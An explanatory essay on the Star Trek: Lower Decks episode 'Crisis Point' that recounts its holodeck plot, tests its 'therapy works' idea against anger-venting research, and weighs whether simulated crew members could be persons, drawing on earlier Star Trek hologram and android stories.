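# Star Trek: Lower Decks' "Crisis Point" and its simulated crew

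## What happens in the episode, and who is simulated

"Crisis Point" is the ninth episode of the first season of *Star Trek: Lower Decks*, an American animated comedy. It runs 27 minutes, and the streaming service CBS All Access released it on 1 October 2020. Ben Rodgers wrote it and Bob Suarez directed it. A junior officer makes computer copies of the people he serves with, and a colleague turns the copies into the cast of a violent film. The copies talk, grieve and die on screen. A viewer can see them as characters in a fiction, as persons, or as likenesses whose treatment can wrong the officers they portray. Much of the argument over these readings depends on who is real in each scene, which several published accounts of the episode confuse.

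Mike McMahan created *Lower Decks* and ran its first season. The series takes place in 2380 aboard the Cerritos, one of the least important ships in Starfleet, the service to which most Star Trek heroes belong. It follows four ensigns with menial jobs, whereas other Star Trek series mostly follow the officers on the bridge. Beckett Mariner is the rebel. According to Christine Dinh's official profile for StarTrek.com, *Star Trek: Lower Decks*, she finished top of her class at the Academy, served on five ships and doesn't want to be promoted. Brad Boimler badly wants a promotion. D'Vana Tendi works under the ship's doctor and comes from the Orions, a people with a reputation for piracy. Sam Rutherford is an engineer with a cybernetic implant. The ship's captain, Carol Freeman, is Mariner's mother, which the two of them keep secret from the crew.

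### How a holodeck works

A holodeck is a room on a Star Trek ship where a computer uses projected light, force fields and replicated matter (also used to make meals) to create solid, interactive settings and characters. The characters are holograms that look and talk like living beings, and visitors can touch them. The holograms' intelligence varies with the program, from none to a convincing imitation of a person, and in some Star Trek stories they become self-aware. Users give orders by voice or call up the arch, a control panel that also serves as the exit.

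A holodeck normally protects its users from injury, so a living person can go through a battle there and walk out unhurt. What it creates does not usually last outside the room. In their TrekCore piece *Star Trek: Lower Decks Review*, Jim Moorhouse and Ken Reilly note that the simulated blood on Tendi vanishes the moment she leaves. Unlike in many Star Trek stories, the holodeck does not break down and trap or endanger people in this episode. Mariner chooses everything she does there.

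### From the planet to the program

Everyone in the opening scenes is real. On an alien planet, Mariner helps a lizard people pull down a statue of the ruler of the rats, who eat the lizards. She expects her mother, Freeman, to approve. Freeman arrives and tells her to stand down, because the Prime Directive forbids Starfleet officers to interfere in other worlds' affairs. They quarrel, as they have before. Freeman then asks the rats whether they would stop eating the lizards if she gave them food replicators. Keith R.A. DeCandido calls this "a very Trek solution" in Reactor's *Guys, therapy works!* (2020).

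Mariner expects to go to the brig, but Freeman sends her to therapy, which Mariner minds much more. The ship's counsellor, Dr. Migleemo, is a birdlike alien who talks in food metaphors and thinks she needs an outlet for her rage. She overturns his table and goes to the holodeck, where Tendi and Rutherford are shooting clay pigeons with a hologram of Leonardo da Vinci. He is the first simulated character in the episode, and he appears again at the end.

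Boimler comes in and asks for the room. He has an interview with Freeman later that day for a workshop in advanced diplomacy, and he wants to rehearse it on a simulated crew. He has loaded seven years of the crew's private logs, or recorded diaries, without asking anyone, so that the holograms will answer as the real officers would. Mariner sees a better use for the simulation. At the arch, she dictates a script that opens, according to Moorhouse and Reilly, with "Interior. Rickety catwalk. Night." The title *Crisis Point: The Rise of Vindicta* then replaces Boimler's simulated bridge.

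From here on the program has two makers. The holograms' personalities come from the logs that Boimler loaded, and their situation comes from Mariner.

### Who is who in the film

Four living people enter the film. Mariner plays its villain, Vindicta, a space pirate who introduces herself as "vengeance personified". Tendi and Rutherford play Vindicta's henchmen, an Orion pirate queen and a cyborg. Boimler refuses his part as a pirate, so a hologram called Shempo, a feebler version of him, takes it. Boimler stays with the simulated crew as himself and keeps asking his interview questions during the action. Everyone else is a hologram, including Freeman, her first officer Jack Ransom, the security chief Shaxs, the chief engineer Andy Billups and the ship's doctor T'Ana. There is also a holographic Mariner, whom the real Mariner has not anticipated.

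Vindicta is the real Mariner in costume. The episode's official one-sentence summary, which Gizmodo's *In This Exclusive Lower Decks Clip, a Simulation Teeters on the Brink* printed the day before release, describes Mariner repurposing the program "to cast herself as the villain". The two Mariners are easy to confuse. StarTrek.com's clip *Meet Vindicta* (2020), posted four days after the release, has a caption that introduces a "character" of that name without mentioning Mariner. When the two Mariners meet, the hologram behaves like a Starfleet officer, while the living woman wears the black eye make-up. Contributors to TV Tropes report that the fanfare for the hologram's entrance is titled "The Real Mariner" on the soundtrack album. That may be a fair comment on her character, but the hologram is the simulated Mariner.

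### The attack on the Cerritos

In the film, a simulated admiral tells the simulated Freeman that strangers posing as a Starfleet crew have visited a planet, and sends the Cerritos to investigate. After a very long parody of the ship-admiring scenes in the Star Trek films, the Cerritos arrives and Vindicta's ship appears. Vindicta insults Freeman over the viewscreen, calling her Starfleet's errand girl, and kills Shempo for bringing her the wrong drink. By the time the bridge crew notice they are watching a recording, Vindicta has boarded with Tendi and Rutherford.

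She then shoots nearly everyone she meets. Ransom dies just before he can tell Boimler which food Freeman is allergic to. Shaxs dies when Vindicta throws the explosive severed head of a Borg (one of Star Trek's cyborg villains) at him. All of the dead are holograms. Rutherford soon drops out of the slaughter. He realizes he can tell the simulated Billups anything without consequences, so he runs to engineering and tells him he is a wonderful boss, and they work together to keep the ship in the air. Tendi goes along with Vindicta for longer, until Vindicta proposes torturing the simulated T'Ana. Tendi objects, tells Mariner "This is not you" and walks out through the arch.

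On the bridge, Mariner begins to voice her own grievances against her mother while playing the pirate Vindicta. She shouts at the simulated Freeman about never taking her side, though Vindicta and the captain have only just met. Bubbleblabber's *Star Trek: Lower Decks* review notes how much this confuses the hologram. The simulated Freeman has a daughter called Mariner somewhere aboard, but she has no way to know that the real Mariner is playing Vindicta, so she cannot give the answers Mariner wants.

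Vindicta blows up her own ship, and the blast knocks the Cerritos out of orbit. It crashes on the planet, and its saucer-shaped main hull rolls across the landscape on its edge. In the wreckage, Vindicta and the simulated Freeman fight hand to hand. Vindicta picks up a piece of broken metal and is about to stab Freeman when the second Mariner flies in with a kick and says, "Get off my mom, you bitch!" The second Mariner beams (teleports) Freeman to safety and turns to face Vindicta.

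This is the simulated Mariner, who exists because Boimler loaded Mariner's logs along with everyone else's. The real Mariner is annoyed to learn this. She has been trying to kill a simulated copy of her mother, and her own copy has stopped her.

### Mariner against Mariner

At first, neither can land a decisive blow because each knows how the other fights. This puzzles the hologram, who doesn't know whom she is fighting. Vindicta presses her advantage by using what she knows about her opponent. She knows that the hologram dressed up for Halloween as Toby the Targ, a character from Star Trek's children's stories, when she was well past the age for it, and that she secretly loves the warp core, the ship's engine, despite her supposed cynicism.

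At the scene's turning point, she accuses the other Mariner of breaking rules only because everyone expects it of her. A real badass, she says, would "do the hard thing and just be a good officer." She finishes with "They're not casting you as the villain. You are." Then she grabs the hologram by the hair and throws her down the length of the wrecked bridge.

Some accounts give these lines to the wrong speaker. Marie Brownhill's GameIndustry recap, *Crisis Point*, has the hologram say them to Vindicta, and DeCandido in Reactor likewise credits the hologram with bringing up Mariner's self-sabotage. David Atwell, in Reel World Theology's *Crisis Point*, quotes the lines and correctly attributes them to Mariner, who is playing Vindicta and addressing the hologram. The error makes the simulation seem more impressive, because a computer copy of Mariner appears to tell her what is wrong with her.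 In the episode, she works that out unaided while shouting at the hologram as Vindicta, the villain role she gave herself in the film.

IMDb's *Crisis Point* page quotes the hologram's half of the exchange and names the speakers. The hologram says Vindicta knows a lot about her but has missed one big thing: "I may hate protocol, but I don't hate this ship." She says she doesn't hate the crew either, because she works with her best friends, and that the captain is her mother and she would do anything for her.

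Vindicta disagrees, saying that hating the captain is the holographic Mariner's "whole thing" and that she never stops complaining about her. The hologram admits that Freeman is hard on her and that she herself is a pain. But she says she would be finished in Starfleet if Freeman threw her off the Cerritos, so keeping her aboard is how an overbearing mother looks after her. Vindicta then accuses her of caring only about herself. The hologram laughs and asks why she let Vindicta beat her up "to buy time for everyone to get off the ship" before the self-destruct went off. Vindicta says "Wait! What?" as the timer behind them runs through its last two seconds, and the Cerritos explodes.

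So the hologram has been losing on purpose, or at least losing slowly. How many people she saved is less clear. Rutherford says he beamed the whole crew out before the crash, but Freeman is still ordering survivors off the ship afterward, and according to CBR's recap, "a select few" were left aboard. Either way, the simulated Mariner stayed behind when she could have left, which answers Vindicta's charge.

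In this argument, Mariner is the accuser, and the defender is a simulation of her that the computer built from her diaries. The simulation's affection for the ship was presumably already in those diaries, though the real Mariner would never have expressed it to anyone's face.

### After the explosion

The explosion stops the program, with both Mariners dead in the film's story. The simulated Mariner is gone, and the real one stands unhurt in the holodeck beside Boimler and Rutherford. She concludes, with some surprise, that therapy works.

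The next scenes are real again. Mariner apologises to Tendi and Freeman, and thanks Freeman for looking out for her. Freeman has never heard her daughter talk like this, so she suspects a trick and goes to Migleemo to find out what Mariner is planning. Rutherford and the simulated Billups had become best friends by the end of the film and walked off into the distance together, but when Rutherford sees the real Billups in the same bar, he can't bring himself to speak to him.

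Boimler returns to the holodeck for one last tip before his interview and resumes the program. The film has moved on to a memorial for the simulated Mariner, and Boimler is the only real person there. In her eulogy, the simulated Freeman tells her crew that Mariner was her daughter. This is also true of the real Mariner and Freeman, which Boimler did not know. She adds that anyone who had learned the secret could have expected expulsion and perhaps a court-martial. Boimler panics, shuts the program down and goes to his interview with the real Freeman. He blurts out Mariner's name, cannot explain why and runs from the room, and Freeman concludes that he didn't prepare.

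The last scene has no living person in it. On a green planet, in a copy of the ending of *Star Trek II: The Wrath of Khan*, Vindicta bursts out of a torpedo casing among the trees and swears revenge. The simulated Leonardo da Vinci, last seen shooting clay pigeons, kills her with a shot and winks at the audience. This is the episode's only holographic Vindicta, since Mariner played the part herself until she gave it up when the ship exploded. A contributor to the Explaining Errors in Star Trek Wiki asks why the computer would create her, when she was Mariner's role and not part of Boimler's program, and wonders whether it was a glitch. The episode gives no reason, but Mariner had rewritten the program as a film about Vindicta, and it had already replaced one missing actor, using Shempo when Boimler turned down his part.

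## The case for treating the simulated crew as fiction

The simplest view is that the simulated crew are parts in a film and a tool for Mariner, who ordered it. On this view, she murders nobody because the characters are not real people. The show's creator, Mike McMahan, talks about the episode in a similar way. In TrekCore's interview *Mike McMahan on Star Trek: Lower Decks* (2021), he described it as "parodying the movies" and having that turn into "a big character therapy episode". He told TrekCore a few weeks later that the series is about "finding personal truths". In these descriptions, the holograms matter for the jokes they allow and for what Mariner learns from them.

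### How the parody works

The parody works mostly by closely copying the films' conventions and applying them to a ship that doesn't deserve them. In *Star Trek: The Motion Picture* (1979), Captain Kirk circles the refitted Enterprise in a shuttle for four minutes and forty-four seconds, according to DeCandido in Reactor. Freeman and her officers gaze at the Cerritos for about one minute. The two scenes take up roughly the same share of their running times, which are 132 minutes for the film and 27 for the cartoon.

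Some of the jokes are about cameras. J.J. Abrams filled his 2009 *Star Trek* with lens flares, the streaks that bright lights leave in a camera lens. A cartoon has no lens, so the animators had to add the flares on purpose. They also added film grain, and black bars that turn the picture into widescreen when Mariner's program starts. The bars mark what happens between them as a fictional film.

Vindicta is a standard Star Trek film villain. She quotes Shakespeare, as General Chang does in *The Undiscovered Country* (1991), and Khan quotes Melville in *The Wrath of Khan* (1982). Such villains usually have a private grudge against the captain and explain it at length, which suits Mariner. Ships are also often wrecked in the films. They come down in flames, whereas the saucer of the Cerritos rolls away "like a tossed coin", as Moorhouse and Reilly put it.

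*The Undiscovered Country* ended with the signatures of the original cast, who were saying goodbye. "Crisis Point" ends its film the same way, but with the characters' signatures. A commenter at Reactor noticed that Boimler dots his i with a Starfleet badge.

These conventions also make the deaths feel less serious. Gizmodo's *Lower Decks Paid Homage to Star Trek's Cinematic Legacy to Incredible Effect* (2020) lists the sudden gore among the habits of the films. On this reading, the blood shows off the effects budget. The killings are also timed like punchlines. Ransom's interrupts a sentence about a food allergy. The living players keep remarking that they are in a film, and Rutherford defends an implausible rescue by saying, "You can do all sorts of beaming stuff in a movie!"

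The only character mourned in the film is its heroine, the simulated Mariner, who gets a eulogy largely because Spock got one in *The Wrath of Khan*. Films of this kind have taught audiences to save their grief for the leading characters, so a viewer who laughs at Ransom's death and is touched by the memorial needn't have any theory about holograms.

Leigh Monson, in What to Watch's review of "Crisis Point", thinks the episode is too reverent to make fun of the films it imitates, and waited in vain for some acknowledgment that the long flight around the ship was excessive. This criticism concerns the comedy, and the holograms can still be seen as film characters, though in a more respectful film.

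### The critics' therapy reading

DeCandido places the episode in a history of what people do on holodecks. He writes that the early stories were tame and that *Deep Space Nine* later made clear that many customers would want sex. "Crisis Point" adds "cathartic, consequence-free violence as a therapeutic tool". He finds the nearest precedent in the film *First Contact* (1996), in which Captain Picard machine-guns Borg on a holodeck, but he thinks that scene was neither very therapeutic nor free of consequences.

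In his "Crisis Point" review, the reviewer known as Jammer says the benefit comes from the conversation: "Who better to tell you the truth than an AI version of yourself?" He adds that Mariner and the simulated Freeman can say things to each other that mother and daughter never would in life. He also credits the episode for making him uneasy about the planned murder of the simulated mother and how far into her rage Mariner will go.

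Atwell divides the session in two. In the first half Mariner vents, which fails because catharsis (the release of pent-up emotion) brings brief relief without addressing the cause. In the second she examines herself, which succeeds because she finally has a listener who knows her completely, as her friends, counsellor and mother could not. This fits the plot better than DeCandido's version does. Mariner gets no calmer as she kills. She goes from shooting strangers in corridors to proposing torture and then to stabbing her mother's image, until an argument with her double stops her.

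The simulated Mariner raises a difficulty for the fiction view. Film characters say what a writer gives them to say, but nobody wrote the simulated Mariner's lines, and the real Mariner didn't know she was in the cast. A defender can reply that the computer drew the lines from Mariner's private logs, so meeting the hologram is like reading an old diary and finding that you used to be happier than you remember. This is a good reply about the hologram's opinions. It is weaker on her conduct, because she prolongs a losing fight to give other people time to escape, and a diary can't act.

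### Testing "therapy works": the violence

Atwell supports the first half of his argument with an experiment from the psychologist Brad Bushman's *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (2002). Bushman had 600 students write a short essay on abortion, then gave each of them harsh marks from a fictitious fellow student, with the comment "This is one of the worst essays I have read!" He randomly assigned them to three groups of 200. One group hit a punching bag while thinking about the critic, whose supposed photograph was on a screen. Another hit the bag while thinking about getting fit. The third sat quietly for two minutes.

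Students then rated their anger on a form with 15 adjectives, scored from 15 to 75. They also played a reaction game in which they could blast the critic with noise, and Bushman measured aggression by the loudness and length of the blasts.

| Group | Average anger | Average aggression (standardized) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the bag, thought about the critic | 29.78 | 0.21 |
| Hit the bag, thought about fitness | 27.32 | 0.01 |
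| Sat quietly | 26.25 | −0.21 |

The students who pictured their critic came out angrier and more aggressive than those who did nothing, by about three tenths of a standard deviation on each measure. One of them punched a hole in the laboratory wall. The fitness group hit the bag more often, yet its anger did not differ reliably from that of the group that did nothing. Atwell blurs this point when he quotes the study as finding that catharsis "increased rather than decreased anger and aggression". In his summary, Bushman wrote that about rumination, meaning dwelling on the offence.

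The distinction makes things worse for Mariner, because she is dwelling on the offence more intensely than Bushman's students, who had only a photograph. She is armed and facing a simulation with her mother's face, voice and temper.

The wider evidence is slightly more favorable to venting. *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) pooled 154 research reports covering 10,189 people. Calming activities such as meditation and slow breathing reduced anger and aggression by an average of 0.63 standard deviations. Activities that raise the heart rate reduced them by only 0.02, and the aggressive ones among these, including punching bags and rage rooms, by 0.03. Venting therefore had almost no effect on average. This is a milder result than Bushman's earlier comparison of venting to "using gasoline to put out a fire" suggests,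 but it still gives Mariner no reason to expect that shooting simulated crewmates will cure her anger.

This may not apply to Mariner, for two reasons. First, ball games reduced anger (−0.36, from only seven results), and Kjærvik and Bushman suspect that play helps. Mariner's film is a game as well as a rampage. Second, critics have long complained that experimenters tested the wrong thing. The online book Psychological Self-Help argues that hitting a bag while thinking about a rude stranger is hardly what therapists mean by catharsis, and that Freud would have seen it differently. Mariner's shouting at the simulated Freeman for never taking her side is closer to what therapists mean.

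A 1977 review that Bushman summarizes makes Mariner's case harder to classify. The review concluded that venting can calm the body if people direct it at the person who provoked them and expect no retaliation, but that venting at a substitute doesn't. A hologram of Freeman is a substitute that looks and talks exactly like her, and none of these studies included a substitute like that.

Symbolic acts can relieve anger. Kanaya and Kawai (2024), in *Anger is eliminated with the disposal of a paper*, insulted people's writing in much the same way, then had them write down what had happened and what they thought about it. Throwing the paper away or shredding it removed the anger, while keeping it in a file on the desk did not. Shredding a page is very different from stabbing a likeness, but the result is evidence against any general rule that acting on a stand-in is useless.

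Mariner's own report is weak evidence that the simulation helped her. Moments after the explosion, she declares that therapy works, but people often report feeling better after venting. Bushman told ScienceAlert that "any good feeling we get from venting actually reinforces aggression". Her behavior afterward is better evidence. She apologizes to Tendi, thanks her mother, and makes peace with her mother in the next episode.

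### Testing "therapy works": the conversation

If anything in the session helped Mariner, it was more likely the argument with her double. In Kjærvik and Bushman's review, calming activities that also involved thinking had about twice the effect of those that didn't (−0.73 against −0.34). But thinking made no detectable difference when the activity increased arousal, and Mariner argues with her double during a fistfight.

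*Emotion Regulation and Aggression* (Smith, Jones and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to expect modest results. Across 171 studies, people who managed their emotions in helpful ways were only slightly less aggressive (a correlation of −0.09, which lost significance after a correction for publication bias). Unhelpful habits were much more strongly linked to aggression (0.33). These are correlations, so they can't show what caused what.

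The closest real equivalent of Mariner's conversation comes from virtual reality. In *Conversations between Self and Self as Sigmund Freud* (2015), Osimo, Slater and colleagues scanned people to build virtual bodies that looked like them. Each participant described a personal problem from inside the lookalike body. They then switched to a second body, watched and heard the lookalike describe the problem, gave it advice, and switched back to hear that advice. People's moods improved more when the second body was Freud's than when it was another copy of themselves, and the improvement was larger when Freud's body moved in time with their own. The researchers suggest that a different body gives people some distance from their usual way of thinking.

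Slater and colleagues followed this in 2019 with a study that included a comparison group, whose members talked to a virtual Freud that gave only scripted replies. A week later, more than 80 per cent of those who had swapped bodies reported a change in their problem, compared with fewer than half of the comparison group. These results are also self-reported, but the reported change at least lasted beyond the session.

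Mariner's position is surprisingly close to the successful version. Dressed as somebody else and facing a figure who looks like her, she gives herself the best advice she gets all season, which is to do the hard thing and be a good officer. The experiments lend some support to that part of the scene. They are less relevant to the hologram's side of the argument, because the laboratory participant supplied both voices, while Mariner hears an answer she didn't compose.

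### What the killing does to Mariner

Tendi walks out before any of this. One of her two complaints is that Mariner cast her as a pirate because she is an Orion. Tendi points out that many Orions are not pirates, though her claim that they haven't been for over five years is a weak defence. Monson observes that the simulated chaos hurts Mariner's real friends. This is consistent with the fiction view, because a role in a story can insult the real person asked to play it.

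She also objects to the torture of the simulated T'Ana. She tells Mariner, "This is not you", which is a remark about Mariner rather than about the doctor's suffering.

Immanuel Kant made a similar argument about animals in his lectures on ethics. He held that people have no direct duties to animals, which he thought lacked self-consciousness. On this account, a man who shoots his dog when it is too old to work does the dog no injustice, but he damages the kindness in himself that he owes to other people. Kant thought the damage would spread, and he pointed to William Hogarth's engravings *The Four Stages of Cruelty*, which begin with children tormenting animals and lead to murder.

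The argument applies easily to holograms, since it depends on how closely the victim resembles a human being, not on whether the victim has rights. A dog resembles a human somewhat, while the simulated T'Ana looks and talks exactly like the doctor Tendi works for. So someone can believe the simulated crew are pure fiction and still think Mariner ought to stop.

The argument also seems to count against novelists who kill their characters and actors who play murderers, though no one worries about their kindness. Tendi's behaviour suggests where a line might go. She tolerates a good deal of shooting, which is standard in action films, but leaves when Mariner wants to torture someone. A person can shoot a hologram without thinking about it, but torture means attending to the victim's pain and wanting more of it.

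Whether such play hardens people is a question of fact. Bushman's study gives slight evidence that it does, since students who pictured their critic while hitting a punching bag later subjected someone they believed was real to more noise. Mariner is a counterexample, at least in the story, because she leaves the holodeck gentler than she entered it.

*Star Trek: Voyager* had already shown a killing of this sort in "Meld" (1996). Tuvok, the ship's security chief, is a Vulcan, a species that prizes emotional control. He joins minds with a murderer to understand the man's motive and absorbs some of his violence. In the mess hall, the cook, Neelix, pesters Tuvok to smile until Tuvok strangles him. Tuvok then orders the computer to end the program, and the viewer learns that this Neelix was a hologram.

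The audience's relief at that moment is good evidence of how naturally people adopt the fiction view, since what looked like a murder becomes a bad sign about Tuvok. But the scene doesn't support Kant's theory of how cruelty grows, because Tuvok's violence came from the murderer's mind and the simulation only revealed it. He takes the warning seriously and shuts himself in his quarters. Tendi's remark makes sense for the same reason. Even if killing holograms doesn't affect Mariner's character, a friend who watches her enjoy it has learned something worrying about the state she is in.

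### "Crisis Point 2" and the limits of the tool

The show returned to the subject in 2022 with "Crisis Point 2: Paradoxus", also written by Ben Rodgers, in which Boimler makes the film this time. In Den of Geek's *How Star Trek: Lower Decks Lovingly Skewers Classic Trek Movies* (2022), McMahan said that some Star Trek films are made as if they were "all-important" when they only had to be Star Trek, and that Boimler tries to make one of those. Boimler dismisses Mariner's film as "a sad little tantrum so you could murder the crew" (quoted in The Avocado's review of the sequel) and calls his own an examination of the human condition.

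Early in the story, Boimler learns that William, a duplicate of him created by a transporter accident, has died in his sleep from a gas leak. He abandons the plot he wrote and follows a minor character, a prophet who promises universal truth from a god called Ki-ty-ha. At first Mariner can't understand why he is chasing randomly generated side plots instead of playing the story he created. Once she hears about William, she encourages him to go on, since it worked for her.

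It doesn't work for him. The god is a glowing stone idol that recites platitudes, and inside it Boimler finds the Wright brothers' aeroplane from Kitty Hawk, a twist he complains makes no sense. He collapses from dehydration and hallucinates Captain Sulu, of the original Enterprise, who gives him better advice. Sulu tells him that someone who dwells on the chance of a meaningless death will miss the joys that are just as unpredictable. William is actually alive; Starfleet's secret service faked his death. The Spool's *Star Trek: Lower Decks tests the limits of what fiction can do for us* (2022) takes the episode as a warning against using stories to settle questions that philosophers have worked on for millennia.

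The contrast between the prophet and the simulated Mariner fits the view of the holodeck as a tool. The simulated Mariner was based on years of the real Mariner's diaries, so she had something to tell the real one. The computer improvised the prophet to fill out a scene, and nobody had given it an answer to Boimler's question.

Meanwhile, Tendi and Rutherford quarrel over how seriously to take the story. Tendi becomes acting captain when Boimler wanders off, and loves it. Rutherford makes jokes and stops for snacks. Then the simulated T'Ana, whose proposed torture drove Tendi out of the first film, takes a shot meant for Rutherford and dies in Tendi's arms. When Rutherford makes another joke, Tendi loses her temper.

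Tendi tells Rutherford that she wants to be a captain one day, and that his clowning makes her afraid nobody would respect her as one. She doesn't give the death of a doctor moments earlier as a reason. Rutherford tells her she would be a great leader and plays the rest of the film properly for her sake.

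## The case for treating the simulated crew as persons

Neither Tendi nor Rutherford suggests that the simulated T'Ana lost anything by dying. A commenter on DeCandido's review of "Crisis Point" at Reactor had raised that possibility two years before the sequel. DeCandido called the episode's violence "consequence-free", and the commenter, ED, replied that Star Trek's holograms acquire sentience "far too often" for anyone to assume that abusing them like video game characters is "either ethical or sensible". ED cited the Hirogen, alien hunters whose holographic prey rose up and killed them.

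Prey that shoots back is a reason for caution even if it has no mind, but the ethical half of ED's remark applies only if holograms can be wronged. An essay at TV Obsessive gives the example of a desk, which a vandal can destroy but cannot wrong. Human beings can be wronged, and Star Trek's many aliens suggest that human biology isn't the reason. The essay proposes sentience (the capacity to feel), self-consciousness and the ability to direct one's own life as better candidates. A being with these features would have interests that count for its own sake, which would make it a person whether it was made of flesh or of light and force fields. If the simulated Ransom had these features, Mariner killed a person.

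### What earlier Star Trek stories decided

The best-known precedent is "The Measure of a Man" (1989), from *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. Data, an android, is an officer on the Enterprise. The scientist Bruce Maddox wants to take him apart to learn how to build more like him. Data resigns to avoid this, but Maddox says Data can't resign because he is Starfleet's property. The judge, Phillipa Louvois, agrees with Maddox at first but then grants a hearing. She has no staff, so Captain Picard has to defend Data, and the first officer, Riker, has to argue against his friend, which he does well. According to DeCandido's 2011 account for Tor.com, Riker has Data bend steel, removes Data's forearm and finally switches him off.

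Picard responds by presenting the contents of Data's luggage, which include a hologram of a crewmate Data was once close to. He then asks Maddox what sentience requires, and Maddox names intelligence, self-awareness and consciousness. In the dialogue copied into *Data and the Nature of Sentience*, a Physics Forums thread, Maddox defines intelligence as the ability "to learn and understand, and to cope with new situations", and admits that Data has it. He defines self-awareness as being conscious of your own existence and actions. Data shows this by explaining that he is at a hearing about whether he is a person or property, and that his life may depend on it. Nobody in the room can test for consciousness, and Maddox can't prove that even Picard is sentient.

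Maddox also hopes to build hundreds of androids, and Picard argues that if they are even slightly conscious, Starfleet will have created a race of slaves. Louvois says she doesn't know whether Data has a soul, or whether she has one herself, and rules that he has the right to choose. Data wins without passing the third test because Louvois can't rule out that he is conscious.

In "Elementary, Dear Data" (1988), Data is playing Sherlock Holmes on the holodeck when his friend Geordi La Forge mistakenly asks the computer for an opponent capable of defeating Data, rather than Holmes. The computer creates a version of Holmes's enemy, Professor Moriarty, who is conscious, according to Swapna Krishna's *Who is Professor James Moriarty?* on StarTrek.com. In DeCandido's account of the episode, Moriarty can summon the holodeck's arch and talk to the computer, and he draws a picture of the Enterprise.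 He complains that "my mind is crowded with images", a line that the fan encyclopedia Memory Alpha quotes in its article on sentience. He asks to go on existing, and argues that he thinks and therefore is. Moriarty gets no hearing, but Picard doesn't dispute his argument. Picard has no way to take him off the holodeck, so he stores the program and promises to look for one.

In "Ship in a Bottle" (1993), an engineer called Barclay accidentally reactivates Moriarty after four years, and Moriarty says he felt them pass. He takes over the ship to win freedom for himself and a holographic countess, but Picard tricks the couple into believing they have left in a real shuttle. They are actually touring a simulated galaxy inside a small memory device, which will keep running for the rest of their lives. Picard acts as though it would be wrong to cut Moriarty's life short but acceptable to deceive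 him for the rest of it.

ED's Hirogen come from a two-part *Voyager* story, "Flesh and Blood" (2000). They have turned a ship into a large holodeck for hunting practice and altered the holograms to feel pain and die repeatedly. The holograms disable the safety controls and kill all but one of the hunters aboard. They then kidnap the Doctor, Voyager's holographic physician, to treat their wounded, and he is surprised that holograms can be wounded. He takes their side in a heated argument with his captain, Kathryn Janeway, but their leader, Iden, turns out to be as fond of hunting as the Hirogen were. Iden also tries to liberate some holograms from a mining ship, but they don't understand him, and Voyager's engineer explains that their programs aren't complex enough. Nobody rules on the holograms' status, and the Doctor ends up shooting Iden to save a Hirogen's life. The mining holograms are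 relevant to the simulated crew because they show that Star Trek's holograms can run on much the same technology and still differ in whether they have minds worth freeing.

The Doctor himself began as a temporary program for emergencies and stayed on because Voyager's human physician died. In "Latent Image" (1999), he discovers that guilt over a patient he couldn't save once nearly broke his program, and that Janeway then deleted his memories of the patient. She had treated him as faulty equipment, but she comes to accept that he has a right to work through the guilt as anyone else would.

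The law is slower to recognize holograms as persons. In "Author, Author" (2001), the Doctor writes an interactive novel, *Photons Be Free*, about a holographic doctor whose crewmates mistreat him. The characters are thinly disguised versions of the Doctor's own crewmates, who are hurt, and he agrees to revise it. His publisher releases the unrevised version anyway and refuses to recall it. The arbitrator declines to decide whether the Doctor is a person, but rules that he is an artist with the right to control his work and orders the recall. Some months later, holograms of the same model, whom Starfleet has put to work in a mine, are recommending the novel to one another. In Star Trek's calendar, this happens about three years before "Crisis Point", so when Boimler creates his simulated crew, the law hasn't decided whether even a hologram as accomplished as the Doctor is a person.

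*Starfleet Academy* (2026) is set some eight centuries later, when the Doctor is a teacher and one of the cadets, SAM, comes from a planet of holograms. In "The Life of the Stars", her program starts to fail after a trauma, and her makers can't repair the damage. The Doctor and the head of the academy realize that her makers never gave her a childhood, so she never learned to recover from anything. The makers rebuild her, and the Doctor raises her as his daughter for seventeen years on her planet, while two weeks pass on Earth.

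The Doctor had been keeping his distance from SAM because she reminded him of Belle, the daughter in a holographic family he created in *Voyager*'s "Real Life" (1997). Belle died in an accident inside the program, and he is still grieving for her centuries later. She is a closer precedent for the simulated crew than Moriarty is, because she was an ordinary holodeck character who believed her life was real and never asked to leave it. The Doctor's grief shows that he, a hologram himself, doesn't think of holodeck characters as props, though it can't show that Belle had a mind.

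### The three tests on the simulated Cerritos

By Maddox's definition, the simulated officers are intelligent. Another commenter at Reactor pointed out that Mariner wrote some broad scenarios and set pieces and left the computer to fill in the rest. The holograms therefore have to work out for themselves what to do about Vindicta. In Memory Alpha's account, Freeman tries to negotiate, then orders an evacuation from her wrecked bridge, then climbs the consoles to get away. In engineering, gunfire ruptures a line, and Billups and Rutherford improvise a filter to contain the leak. The simulated Mariner plans furthest ahead, keeping Vindicta busy until the self-destruct goes off.

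Self-awareness is harder to judge. The simulated Mariner accurately describes her own character, including the irritating parts. But Data passed this test by describing his situation, and she couldn't describe hers, because she believes she is an officer on a real ship and remembers a childhood that belongs to someone else.

Picard's argument went beyond Maddox's list. *The Legal Standing of New Life*, an article on StarTrek.com, summarizes his case as resting on Data's hopes, motivations, memories and attachments. The simulated Billups fits this description best, because he acquires some of these during the film. Rutherford is an armed intruder when they meet, but Billups comes to regard him as a friend and proposes that they run off together, get their own ship and do repairs in their own time. The real Billups has no such plan, so the hologram can't have taken it from his logs. The simulated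 Freeman's eulogy is weaker evidence of grief, since a eulogy is expected in a film of this kind.

If the simulated Billups is a person, deleting him destroys experiences that the logs can't restore. The holodeck can recreate deleted characters, and The Avocado's review notes that the bridge officers return as supporting simulations in the sequel. But a Billups rebuilt from the logs, though he would know his engines perfectly, would never have met Rutherford the space marauder.

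The only evidence of whether the simulated crew are conscious is their behavior, and the jokes make it hard to interpret. The simulated Ransom, mortally wounded, spends his last moments discussing cookies with Boimler. He may feel no pain, or the scene may just be written for comedy. Nobody in the episode mentions whether Boimler's program includes pain, as the Hirogen's program did.

### What the simulated crew don't notice

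Moriarty finds the arch within hours of his creation, but none of the simulated officers notices it, learns what it is or asks to live on after the film. A skeptic could take this as a sign that they aren't persons, especially since the living players are careless about what they say. During the admiral's briefing, Boimler remarks that Starfleet would really send the Enterprise, and he attributes the choice of the Cerritos to "artistic license". Rutherford tells Billups that they are in a movie, and Billups doesn't pursue it.

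In "The Big Goodbye" (1988), an ordinary holodeck character, a simulated policeman, learns that Picard comes from another world. He asks Picard whether his own wife and children will still be waiting at home once Picard has gone. Picard says he doesn't know.

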